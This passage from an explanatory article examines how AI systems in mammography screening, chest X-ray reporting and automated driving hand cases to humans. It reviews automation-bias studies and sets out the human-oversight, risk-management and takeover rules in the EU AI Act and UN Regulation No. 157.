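Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, a statistically significant difference, but the increase needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, which gives 262 out of 355 without AI and 338 out of 420 with it. Random assignment should have produced two groups with about the same amount of cancer, yet doctors diagnosed 65 more cases in the AI group. The software helped find 76 more cancers at screening, while interval cancers fell by only 11. Without the software, many of the extra cancers would presumably have come to light more than two years after screening, and some perhaps never. Hernström and colleagues report, somewhat reassuringly,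 that the extra cases were mostly small invasive cancers and that none were low-grade growths confined to the milk ducts, the kind most likely to be harmless.

As a deferral rule, MASAI is unusual in two ways. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the software never handled a case alone. The score also measured how strongly the software suspected cancer, whereas Chow's rule would use how uncertain it was. Examinations that the software was almost sure showed cancer got two readers, as did those that barely reached a score of 10. This makes sense in screening because cancer is rare and a second reader is most useful for the examinations most likely to show it.

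The researchers also deliberately showed the readers the score. They hoped to use automation bias to create a "beneficial bias", making radiologists slower to recall women with low scores and more alert with high ones. But the radiologists did not simply follow the software. They recalled only 38.9% of the women with the special flag, despite the instruction to recall all but obvious false alarms. The results reflect the combined effect of routing, visible scores and marks, so they can't show what the one-or-two-readers rule would achieve alone. They also come from one country, one make of X-ray machine, one AI system and fairly experienced radiologists.

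Other designs have also done well. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study in which AI replaced one of the two radiologists reading each mammogram. One radiologist with AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists did. AI alone found 0.98 times as many, which met the study's standard for being no worse. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that PRAIM, an observational study of 463,094 women in Germany, found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 5.7 per 1,000 screened without it.

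### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, goes further than MASAI by removing the radiologist from some cases. It issues a final report when it is highly confident that a chest X-ray is normal, and it leaves every other image to a radiologist. This is deferral by confidence in the strict sense. Oxipit obtained a CE mark for ChestLink in 2022, which allows it onto the European market, but the program would not fit the FDA's triage rule, which keeps every case in the reading queue.

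*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2023) tested the program on past X-rays of 1,529 patients from four Danish hospitals. Specialist radiologists had judged 1,100 of the images abnormal and 429 normal. The software would have reported 120 of the normal images by itself, and 10 abnormal ones that it wrongly classified as normal. Its coverage was 130 out of 1,529, or 8.5%, and its selective risk was 10 out of 130, or 7.7%.

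That error rate seems high for a system meant to act only on confident results, but the test was hard because nearly three-quarters of these patients had something abnormal on the image. Only one of the ten missed images showed a critical finding. The radiologists' original reports had picked up about 72% of the abnormal images, compared with 99% for the software. The small share of cases the software can handle is a bigger obstacle to saving work than its errors. MASAI cut readings by 44% by taking the second reader away from most cases, while ChestLink would have taken the only reader away from fewer than one case in ten. It would save more work at a hospital with healthier patients.

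### What clinicians do with wrong advice

Accuracy figures for software do not measure how clinicians respond when it is wrong, so researchers have to test this by deliberately supplying wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into the standard categories of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

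The least experienced radiologists chose the right category for 80% of mammograms when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell less among very experienced radiologists, from 82% to 46%. Some of these cases were probably harder than others, so the wrong suggestions may not fully explain either drop.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger randomised experiment with 457 US hospital clinicians. They diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure in written cases that included a chest X-ray. Their accuracy was 73% without AI help. A reasonably good AI model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, and a model that was deliberately biased, for example to overdiagnose pneumonia in older patients, lowered it by 11.3 points.

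Half of the clinicians also saw an explanation, which highlighted the areas of the X-ray that had influenced the model. With the biased model, some of these highlights had nothing to do with the disease, which should have been a warning. Accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, not significantly less than the drop without the explanation. This raises a concern about the decision-support exemption, which relies on showing clinicians the basis for a recommendation. The comparison isn't exact, because highlighted pixels are harder to interpret than a guideline matched to a patient's test results. But it does show that displaying information doesn't necessarily help clinicians catch an error.

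Language models raise the same problem, and they are closer to exempt software because they can work from a written history and laboratory values. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor worked through six cases and was free to consult or ignore advice from ChatGPT. For one group, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. That group scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the group with unaltered advice.

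Doctors can also make too little use of good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave half of 50 US physicians access to GPT-4 for difficult cases. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored about 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Both trials used models that are now well out of date. Newer models make fewer mistakes, which also gives doctors less practice at spotting them.

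### When the pair does better than either alone

Defenders of human oversight reply that people and software make different mistakes, so together they can do better than either alone. The MASAI results partly support this, since radiologists with AI found more cancers than pairs of radiologists without it. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, where the software points out findings in an image or during a procedure.

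Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments from different fields and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Compared with that baseline, working together tended to improve results when the person performed better alone and to worsen them when the AI did.

Simple arithmetic helps to explain this. Let *s* be the share of cases the software gets right. Let *k* be the share of its correct suggestions on which the clinician also ends up right, and *c* the share of its wrong suggestions that the clinician corrects. Then:

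Accuracy of the pair = *s* × *k* + (1 − *s*) × *c*

The pair beats the software alone only if the clinician corrects more errors than they introduce, that is, if (1 − *s*) × *c* is greater than *s* × (1 − *k*). The table applies this formula to the rates Dratsch and colleagues measured, for software that is right 70% of the time, as in their main set of 40 mammograms, and for software that is right 90% of the time.

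| Radiologists | *k* | *c* | Pair, software 70% right | Pair, software 90% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% | 74% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% | 76% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% | 79% |

Only the very experienced radiologists improve on the weaker software, and only slightly. With the better software, every group does worse than the 90% the software achieves alone. In reality, people rely more on a system that is usually right, so they would accept more of its correct suggestions (a higher *k*) but catch fewer of its wrong ones (a lower *c*), and catching errors is the reason for having a person there. If the software is right 90% of the time, a clinician who wrongly overrides just 2% of its correct suggestions has to catch more than 18% of the wrong ones to improve on it. At 99%, they would have to catch more than 198%,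 which is impossible.

The clinician therefore needs to overturn good advice only rarely, and to have some way of recognising bad advice other than the software's own output. That might be a physical examination, a conversation with the patient, or an independent reading of the image. In the MASAI trial, radiologists read each mammogram before turning on the software's marks, although they could see its risk score from the start. They also learned from follow-up tests on the women they recalled whether the suspicion had been right. A busy doctor who opens a patient's record to find a recommendation already at the top of the screen has neither advantage, yet the software may still qualify for the exemption.

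## Human oversight under the EU AI Act

In the US, some decision-support software can reach clinicians without anyone checking how they will use it. The EU's AI Act is stricter about software it classes as "high-risk". The maker has to design the system so people can oversee it, and the organisation that uses it has to appoint suitable people to do so. But the Act covers what those people must be able to do in much more detail than what the system must do when it reaches its limits.

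High-risk systems fall into two groups. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants, assessing claims for public benefits and identifying people by their faces. Annex I lists EU product laws, including those on medical devices and cars. AI covered by these laws is high-risk if it is the product itself or a safety component of it, and the law requires an outside assessment of the product. The Act calls the maker of a system the "provider" and the organisation that uses it the "deployer". If an employer buys a CV-sorting program from a software company, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. Their duties on high-risk systems start in December 2027 at the earliest. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models.

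### Five abilities and a two-person check

Article 14 is the Act's main provision on human oversight. The European Commission's *Article 14*, a page in the Commission's online guide to the Act, gives the text as amended in July 2026. The provider may build oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. Either way, the people in charge of oversight must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

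1. Understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor it, so that they can detect and deal with anomalies.
2. Remain aware of automation bias.
3. Interpret the output correctly.
4. Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
5. Intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

Suppose an official oversees a program that proposes how much aid a family should receive. Under the first item, the official must be able to notice when something is wrong. A payment a hundred times too large is easy to spot, but one that is 20% too low looks like any other. Article 14 doesn't require the program to flag low-confidence proposals.

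The item on automation bias requires only that overseers be aware of it. That may not be enough, since even the AI-trained doctors in the Pakistani trial did worse when the advice contained errors. The power to reverse an output also has limits. An agency can correct an underpayment later, but an employer can't easily reverse a rejection once someone else has the job.

The stop function works only if a person uses it, so it is not a fallback. The Act also doesn't define a "safe state", and what counts as safe depends on the task. If the official halts the aid program, applications sit in a queue and families wait for money. If a doctor halts an automated insulin pump, the patient may need another source of insulin within hours.

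Article 14 has one stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. In Baum and Laux's terms, this check is a gate, whereas the rest of Article 14 requires only a switch. The rule needs no trigger because it covers every match the deployer wants to act on, however confident the system is.

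A second reviewer catches more errors when they judge independently of the first. If each reviewer wrongly accepts 20% of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% get past both. If the second reviewer knows that the first has approved a match and accepts 70% of the first reviewer's mistakes, 14% get through. EU or national law can also waive the two-person rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it considers the rule disproportionate. Even then, when police use such a system after the event, for example on recorded video, Article 26 forbids them to take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on its output.

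Recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, goes further than Article 14. Where appropriate, it calls for "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself". For example, an insulin pump might have a maximum dose that its software cannot exceed. This limit would prevent the worst errors, but it is not a hand-off, because the pump could still give a wrong dose below the maximum without alerting anyone. The recital also calls for mechanisms that inform overseers whether, when and how to intervene, which is the nearest the Act comes to requiring a signal. Recitals help courts interpret a law but create no duties by themselves.

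### Known limits, fail-safe design and staffing

Other articles cover the system's limits more directly. Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management process for as long as the system is in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as is technically feasible. It must then add controls for the risks it can't eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The remaining risk must be one the provider judges "acceptable".

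Under the same article, the provider must test the system before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to its purpose. The provider chooses the metrics and thresholds, so it could use coverage and selective risk, or just a single accuracy figure for all cases.

Under Article 13, the instructions for use must disclose the limits the provider knows about and describe circumstances that could reduce the system's accuracy or create risks. They must also set out the oversight measures, including technical measures that help deployers interpret the output (*Article 13*, euaiact.com).

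Article 15, on accuracy and robustness, requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from their interaction with people (European Commission, *Article 15*). Providers must take technical and organisational measures to achieve this. They may use technical redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans, but the article requires neither. It also sets no minimum accuracy and leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) tries to make the article easier to use by connecting its requirements to the terms that machine-learning researchers use.

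The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary "competence, training and authority" and the "necessary support". It doesn't limit how many cases one person may oversee. An official who has to approve 600 decisions in a seven-hour day has 42 seconds for each. A regulator could argue that this official lacks the necessary support, but the Act gives no figure to compare the workload with.

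Deployers must also monitor the system and make sure that any input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. This rule sets a trigger and a fixed consequence, but it depends on the deployer noticing the problem, and it takes the whole system out of use rather than transferring a single doubtful case to a person.

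### Does the Act ever require a system to defer?

The Act does not explicitly require a high-risk system to defer when it is uncertain or the case is unfamiliar, but a lawyer could argue that Articles 9 and 15 imply such a duty.

Suppose a program sorts 10,000 job applications, of which 500 list foreign qualifications. In tests, it misjudges 25% of those 500 and 4% of the rest, which makes 125 + 380 = 505 errors. Its overall accuracy is about 95%, so it would pass a test with a threshold of 94%. But the provider now knows that the program often misjudges one group of applicants, which could amount to discrimination. Article 9 requires the provider to reduce that risk by design where feasible before relying on a warning in the manual.

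Deferral is feasible here because the program only has to recognise a foreign qualification and send the application to a recruiter. If recruiters misjudge 10% of these applications, total errors fall from 505 to 430. A provider that knew this and only added a warning would struggle to show that it had reduced the risk as far as design allowed. Article 15 supports deferral, since a system that can recognise its weak cases and still decides them is arguably not "as resilient as possible". Recital 75 describes the mechanism, with the example of a system that safely interrupts its operation when it meets certain anomalies or leaves predetermined boundaries. Article 14 supports deferral too, because oversight must be *effective* and a recruiter who supervises thousands of decisions can hardly find the doubtful ones unless the program marks them.

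The first argument against reading the Act as requiring AI systems to interrupt themselves is its wording. Article 15 makes fail-safe plans optional, and under recital 75 technical solutions "may" include self-interruption. The legislators evidently knew about such mechanisms and chose not to require them, although they did require a fixed human step in other cases, such as face recognition.

Article 9 also requires a result without prescribing the method. The provider could retrain the program on more foreign qualifications or exclude such applications from its intended purpose. Deferral does not always reduce risk, so a general duty to defer would make some systems worse. For example, if recruiters misjudged 30% of the 500 applications, the total number of errors would rise to 530, more than if the program had decided them all.

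The case against a general duty to defer seems stronger. But Article 9 can require deferral in a particular system if it is feasible and nothing else reduces the risk to an acceptable level. An authority would have to show this case by case, and the Act sets no threshold for it to rely on. Courts have not been able to settle the question because the duties do not apply yet.

A provider can, however, use its instructions to make hand-off to a human binding on its customers. If the instructions for the CV program require a recruiter to review every application scored between 40 and 60, Article 26 requires employers to follow that instruction. If the provider includes no such instruction, employers have only their general duties of oversight.

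### Who checks, and on what evidence

For most uses in Annex III, the provider checks its own compliance through a procedure in Article 43 called internal control. The provider examines its own quality system and technical documentation, then signs a declaration. Providers of biometric systems may use internal control only if they follow harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications. Otherwise they need a "notified body", an independent organisation with official authority to assess products. For AI in medical devices, the assessment is part of the procedure that device law already requires, usually with a notified body.

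The technical documentation must cover the system's capabilities and limitations and include signed test reports and an assessment of the human oversight the system needs. National authorities can demand this documentation later. The Act's list of required contents doesn't include a deferral rate or the share of the system's errors that overseers catch. A provider could therefore describe its stop button and training course in detail without measuring whether overseers use the button in time.

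The threshold also matters after approval, because changing it may require a new assessment. The Act calls for one after a "substantial modification", which includes a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026). If the maker of the CV program narrowed its review band from 40–60 to 49–51, recruiters would see far fewer doubtful applications. Whether this needed a new assessment would depend partly on whether the provider had planned for it. Similarly, a US device maker can rely on a change control plan only for the changes that the plan describes.

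### A draft standard and a Spanish guide

Technical standards could supply the detail that the Act leaves out. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting one on human oversight, prEN 18229-3. The British standards body BSI's entry for the draft, *AI trustworthiness framework*, says it covers terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for providers in any sector. The entry from DIN, BSI's German counterpart, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), lists a publication date of 7 August 2026 for the draft and a public comment deadline of 7 October.

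DIN sells the draft but has published its contents list, which covers much more of a hand-off than Article 14 does. It has headings for the "reaction timeframe", for overload and conflict, and for cases in which real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. It also separates oversight into continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and later review. Intervention after an alert is closest to a hand-off, because the person doesn't have to watch for the problem.

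Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), has published a non-binding practical guide to Article 14. For high-risk uses, it generally recommends that a person validate each action before it takes effect. It advises against relying on a person to correct actions afterwards, because the harm may be hard to reverse.

AESIA's most useful proposal is a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs in a test environment to test whether its future overseers notice. For example, an insulin program might propose an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor should mark it as wrong and enter the right one. This would directly measure how well overseers catch errors, a measurement that Article 14 doesn't expressly require.

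| | Draft standard (public contents) | Spanish guide |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Has a section on intervention after an alert; the headings specify no triggering events | Mentions alerts from the system or patient, but sets no conditions for them |
| Time to respond | Has a section on the reaction timeframe; the headings give no figures | Sets no limit |
| Test of overseers | Has a section on testing for automation bias; the headings give no pass mark | Recommends forced errors, with no minimum number or pass mark |
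| Stopping | Has a section on moving to a safe state | Calls for immediate deactivation and mentions a continuity plan |

A pass mark would need to allow for the uncertainty of a small test. If a doctor catches 18 of 20 planted errors, the rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%. People also tend to look harder when they know that a test contains mistakes. Requiring a person to approve every action can prevent a wrong dose but can also delay a necessary one, and the guide's insulin example also doesn't explain what a patient should do if the doctor never validates the dose.

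The draft standard has no legal effect yet, and even after publication it would give providers a presumption of compliance only once the Official Journal cited it. When AESIA revised its guide in December 2025, it still referred to a single draft covering logging, transparency and human oversight. By March 2026, the Serbian standards institute had registered the new part as a separate project (ISS, *prSRPS EN 18229-3*, 2026). To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that AI standards could skip the usual formal vote if the public enquiry went well, with comments held over for the next version. The first edition of the oversight standard could therefore contain flaws that commenters had already found. As of December 2026, CEN and CENELEC do not appear to have announced the outcome of the enquiry.

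A companion draft, CEN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), may matter as much for thresholds because it covers the subject of Article 9, under which providers set their own test thresholds. The draft went out for enquiry in May 2026.

### Later dates, and different rules for cars and aircraft

The rules for Annex III systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026. Less than a week before, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. Its text, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), gives late standards as one reason and delays in setting up national authorities and assessment systems as another. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 14*, an annotated copy of the provision, lists the new dates:

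- 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, such as recruitment and public benefits
- 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I, such as medical devices

Medical devices are listed in Section A of Annex I, so the Act applies to them alongside device law. A maker that sells a retinal screening program like IDx-DR in Europe will have to meet both the device rules and the Act's requirements on risk management, oversight and robustness. A clinic that uses the program will have the staffing duties of a deployer.

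The Omnibus allows some relief from this overlap. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where device law or another Section A law already gives equal or better protection. According to Osborne Clarke's copy of the Omnibus, the relief can limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25. Article 26 is not among them, so a hospital could not use the relief to avoid its duty to assign competent people.

Cars and aircraft are in Section B, where sector law mostly applies in place of the Act. According to Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act, only a few of its articles apply to Section B products, and Articles 9, 13, 14, 15 and 26 are not among them. Instead, the Act amends the vehicle and aviation laws so that the Commission must take the requirements in Articles 8 to 15 into account when it writes new rules on AI safety components. This obligation does not cover the staffing duties in Article 26.

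A carmaker therefore can't satisfy the vehicle rules with a stop button that would meet Article 14. It has to meet requirements written for driving, such as those in UN Regulation No. 157 on the request to take over and the manoeuvre that follows if the driver doesn't respond. The EU has left its more detailed hand-off rules in vehicle law, while the Act's general rules cover areas such as recruitment and benefits, which have no equivalent hand-off rules. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the Omnibus also amended the EU's aviation safety and machinery regulations.

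### Can people do the job that the Act gives them?

Critics of mandatory oversight doubt that people can perform it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies on public bodies' use of algorithms. He concluded from earlier experiments and field studies that people generally cannot do what such policies expect of them. They are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong, and their overrides often make decisions worse or less fair.

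Green's second objection is that requiring oversight can make a flawed system seem acceptable and let the agency and the vendor blame the person who approved the decision when the system causes harm. The official with 42 seconds per case would be easy to blame. Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that its form of oversight works, and get public approval before adopting it.

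Later research supports part of this. Vaccaro and colleagues, for example, found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the Act puts too much weight on providers making people aware of the bias, when system design and working conditions also cause it. They suggest that harmonised standards should refer to current research on how people use AI. That research has large gaps, and a researcher quoted in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, says there is little literature on how to improve judges' use of AI advice.

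There is also evidence that overseers can catch errors. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania whose software had shown staff some wrongly calculated risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when the score was wrong. They had information from the calls and other records, so they could judge a family's situation without the score. An official who sees only the program's proposed payment has much less information for checking it.

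Defenders of the Act can also reply that oversight is only one of its safeguards. Article 14 is meant especially for risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements, so a provider can't use a human overseer to excuse a badly designed system. Green's criticism applies most strongly to policies that rely mainly on human oversight for protection. But the reply is weaker in practice because the provider usually decides for itself whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and may assume the overseer will catch errors.

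The Act does offer a way to challenge that assumption. Article 9 requires testing to ensure that a system complies with all the requirements in the same section of the Act, including effective oversight under Article 14. On a strict reading, a provider would have to test whether people can actually oversee its system, against a threshold set in advance. The results would come close to the evidence Green wants. But a provider could answer that Article 14 governs the design of the system, not the performance of the deployer's staff, so testing the controls is enough. The wording allows either reading. A harmonised standard that required a forced-error test with a pass mark would largely settle the question.

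## Cars that ask the driver to take over

Vehicle law is far more specific about hand-offs than the AI Act. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, applies to cars whose drivers may stop watching the road, and sets time limits for several steps of the hand-off. Regulation No. 171 covers cars that can steer, brake and accelerate too, but whose drivers must keep watching the road.

### The SAE levels

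SAE International's scale of driving automation runs from 0 to 5. At Level 0 the driver does all the sustained steering, braking and accelerating. A Level 1 car controls either its steering or its speed, and a Level 2 car controls both while the driver supervises. At Level 3 the car does all the driving within the conditions it was designed for (its operational design domain), so the driver can do something else but has to take over on request. A Level 4 car doesn't need a driver ready to take over, because it can reach a safe stop by itself. A Level 5 car can do the same wherever a person could drive.

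The levels of driving automation describe how the car and driver divide the work, so a Level 2 car may handle harder roads than a Level 3 car. Hand-off matters most at Level 3, where safety depends on a person who may be reading emails when the car asks them to take over.

Regulation No. 157 covers one kind of Level 3 driving, on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic, which in practice means motorways. The original version allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h. The 01 series of amendments, in force since January 2023, raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed automated lane changes. The figures below come from that revision. In May 2026 the UK proposed further changes, including a duty to report critical incidents to the approval authority. The summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) lists no change to the timing of hand-offs.

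### What triggers a transition demand

The United Nations text requires the system to "recognise all situations in which it needs to transition the control back", so a missed hand-off is a breach of the regulation. The manufacturer must also declare the types of situation that will lead to a transition demand, which is the car's request that the driver take over. An authority can check the car against this list, but the list will not include situations the manufacturer failed to foresee.

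For a planned event, such as the driver's motorway exit, the car must demand that the driver take over early enough for it to stop before the event if the driver never responds. Suppose a car travelling at 130 km/h waits ten seconds for the driver and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the most it should normally use for such a stop. It covers 361 metres while waiting and 163 metres while braking, so the demand must come at least 524 metres before the exit. At 60 km/h, the distance is about 200 metres.

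The car must demand that the driver take over as soon as it detects an unplanned event, such as roadworks or heavy rain, or a fault that prevents it from meeting the regulation's requirements.

The car also demands that the driver take over if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt. It does the same if the driver presses the brake or accelerator, or switches on the indicator, firmly enough to rule out an accidental touch.

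The hand-off can't be the main protection against a crash, because a sudden obstacle may leave the driver too little time to take over. A car approved for 130 km/h must be able to detect road users at least 150 metres ahead, a distance it covers in 4.2 seconds at that speed. If a stationary vehicle comes into view at that range, the car can't wait ten seconds for the driver. It has to stop by itself, which takes about 130 metres when braking at 5 metres per second squared. The regulation therefore requires the system to brake for a blocked lane at all operating speeds, and to make an emergency manoeuvre when a collision is imminent. The transition demand is for problems that leave more time, or that remain after the car has dealt with the immediate danger.

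### Available and attentive drivers

The car must also check continuously that the driver is available to take over. It must treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two separate signs have shown within the last 30 seconds that the driver is available. The regulation's examples are blinking, eye closure, conscious movements of the head or body, and use of a control that only the driver can reach. If the driver fails this check, or the car can no longer monitor two signs, it must immediately give a distinctive warning. If the warning continues for 15 seconds without an appropriate response, the car must issue a transition demand.

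A driver watching a film should pass this check. The regulation separately defines an "attentive" driver as one who is looking at the road or the mirrors, or whose head movements are mainly directed towards driving. A driver can be available for an hour without being attentive, and the car needs to confirm attention only when the driver takes over.

If the driver responds to a takeover demand by taking hold of the wheel, the system may switch off only if it also confirms that the driver is attentive. This guards against someone who grabs the wheel while still looking at a phone. But a driver can also switch the system off by holding the wheel and braking harder than the system does, and the regulation does not explicitly require an attentiveness check in that case. A startled driver might well do this. In the worst cases, the car can reduce or suppress the effect of an input that it detects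 would cause an imminent collision.

### From the demand to a stop

The United Nations regulation requires the demand to combine a visual signal, including a picture of hands and a steering wheel, with a sound, a vibration or both. Within four seconds, the car must escalate the warning and, if it is moving, add a physical signal such as a vibrating seat. The car keeps driving during the demand. It may slow down, but it generally shouldn't stop unless the traffic requires it.

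If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car must begin a minimum risk manoeuvre. Paragraph 5.4 requires it to wait at least ten seconds after the start of the demand. After a severe failure, however, the car may begin immediately. Severe failures include a loss of electrical power, a brake failure, a sudden loss of tyre pressure and some failures in the automated system itself. The manufacturer must declare which failures will allow the car to begin immediately. After such a failure the car may no longer be able to meet the regulation's requirements, but it must still aim to let the driver take over safely.

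During the manoeuvre the car switches on its hazard lights and slows to a standstill in the safest place it can reach. A system approved for more than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes to get there, for example to the hard shoulder. If a lane change would be too risky, the car stops in its own lane. The driver can take over at any point before it stops. Afterwards the system switches off, and the driver can't use it again until they restart the car.

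The car must therefore wait at least ten seconds, and the driver can still take over after that. The regulation sets no general maximum wait. For a planned event, the car can wait only as long as it can still stop before reaching the event. If the driver has fallen asleep on an open motorway, the only limit is the general duty to avoid unreasonable risk.

### The timeline for a sleeping driver

Suppose the driver falls asleep just after the car has recorded two signs that the driver was available. Suppose also that the manufacturer has set the longest permitted intervals for the check and the warning, and that the car begins its manoeuvre as soon as the rules allow.

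| Time | What happens | Distance at 60 km/h | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Driver falls asleep | 0 km | 0 km |
| 30 s | Car treats the driver as unavailable and gives a warning | 0.50 km | 1.08 km |
| 45 s | Transition demand begins | 0.75 km | 1.63 km |
| 49 s | Latest moment for escalation | 0.82 km | 1.77 km |
| 55 s | Earliest start of the minimum risk manoeuvre | 0.92 km | 1.99 km |
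| 59 s or 64 s | Car stops, braking at 4 m/s² | 0.95 km | 2.15 km |

At 130 km/h, the car travels about two kilometres in those 55 seconds, with the driver asleep, before it begins to stop. The sequence can last longer, because the first two intervals are maximums and the last is a minimum. A manufacturer could also make it much shorter, since a camera might detect closed eyes within a few seconds and the regulation lets the system treat the driver as unavailable at any time.

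How dangerous this is depends on what the car can handle alone. It still has to keep its lane, follow traffic and brake for obstacles, so most such journeys would end with the car stopping harmlessly. The danger comes from a second problem in the same minute, such as a fault that leaves the car unable to drive properly. If the driver is awake but reading, the car skips the first 45 seconds of this sequence and begins with the transition demand, so the relevant interval is the ten seconds that follow.

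### What the tests check

Annex 5 of the regulation describes the track tests that an approval authority has to conduct or witness. The tests of driving are fairly detailed. For example, the car must avoid a pedestrian crossing its lane at 5 km/h, and must follow a vehicle that brakes to a standstill at 6 metres per second squared or more. For the hand-off, the annex has a checklist of functions that the authority must verify during the track and road tests. They include:

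- the demand and its escalation, for both planned and unplanned events
- the demand after a fault, or when the driver has left the seat or unbuckled
- the criteria for an available and an attentive driver
- the start of the minimum risk manoeuvre when nobody responds
- the hazard lights, and the block on using the system again after the manoeuvre

Testers may create faults or push the car to the edge of its domain to trigger these functions. The tests provide evidence about the trigger, the signal and the fallback, which is much more than the AI Act requires, but they cover only the car's part in the hand-off. The checklist doesn't require testers to sample ordinary drivers, measure how long they take to take over or assess how well they drive afterwards. An authority could complete it with one professional test driver who knows what is about to happen.

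The road tests in Annex 6 have a similar gap. The authority must test what happens when the driver overrides the system by steering, braking or accelerating. Testing at roadworks, toll stations and the end of the motorway, where the car would have to ask the driver to take over, is only "recommended". If these situations don't occur during the test, the manufacturer may provide documents about them instead. The route must still bring the car close to the limits of its domain.

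The United Nations regulation puts most of its requirements about the driver in Annex 4, which covers the manufacturer's documents. The manufacturer must justify the signs the system uses to judge whether the driver is available, explain how the system confirms that the driver is paying attention, and address foreseeable misuse and mistakes by drivers. The authority examines the safety argument through spot checks. Annex 4 gives "testing with real end users" as one example of a suitable validation method, so a manufacturer may choose others. The regulation therefore sets no measure for its rule that a demand to take over must leave "sufficient time" for a safe transition.

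### Is ten seconds enough?

Mostly using driving simulators, researchers have measured how long people take to respond when a self-driving car asks them to take over. The participant does something else while the car drives. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 such studies. The studies' mean times averaged about 2.7 seconds but ranged from 0.7 to almost 20.

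Some of their findings support the regulation's design. Drivers responded faster to requests with a sound or vibration than to purely visual ones, and the regulation requires a sound, a vibration or both from the start of the request. Drivers with a handheld device responded more slowly, and although the car can suspend a film on its own screen, it can't stop a driver from using a phone or reading a paperback.

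The average is also a poor guide to the slowest drivers, who matter most for a safety limit. Zhang and colleagues found that response times varied more between drivers when the average was longer. Many of the experiments involved an urgent hazard, which makes people respond faster. A driver who gets a non-urgent request before a motorway exit may take much longer.

In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control when nothing urgent was happening. The median response took about 4.5 seconds, or 6 seconds when the drivers had been reading. But the slowest response took almost 26 seconds without reading and 21 seconds with it. Some drivers may have been in no hurry, so these figures don't establish how slow they would have been in an emergency.

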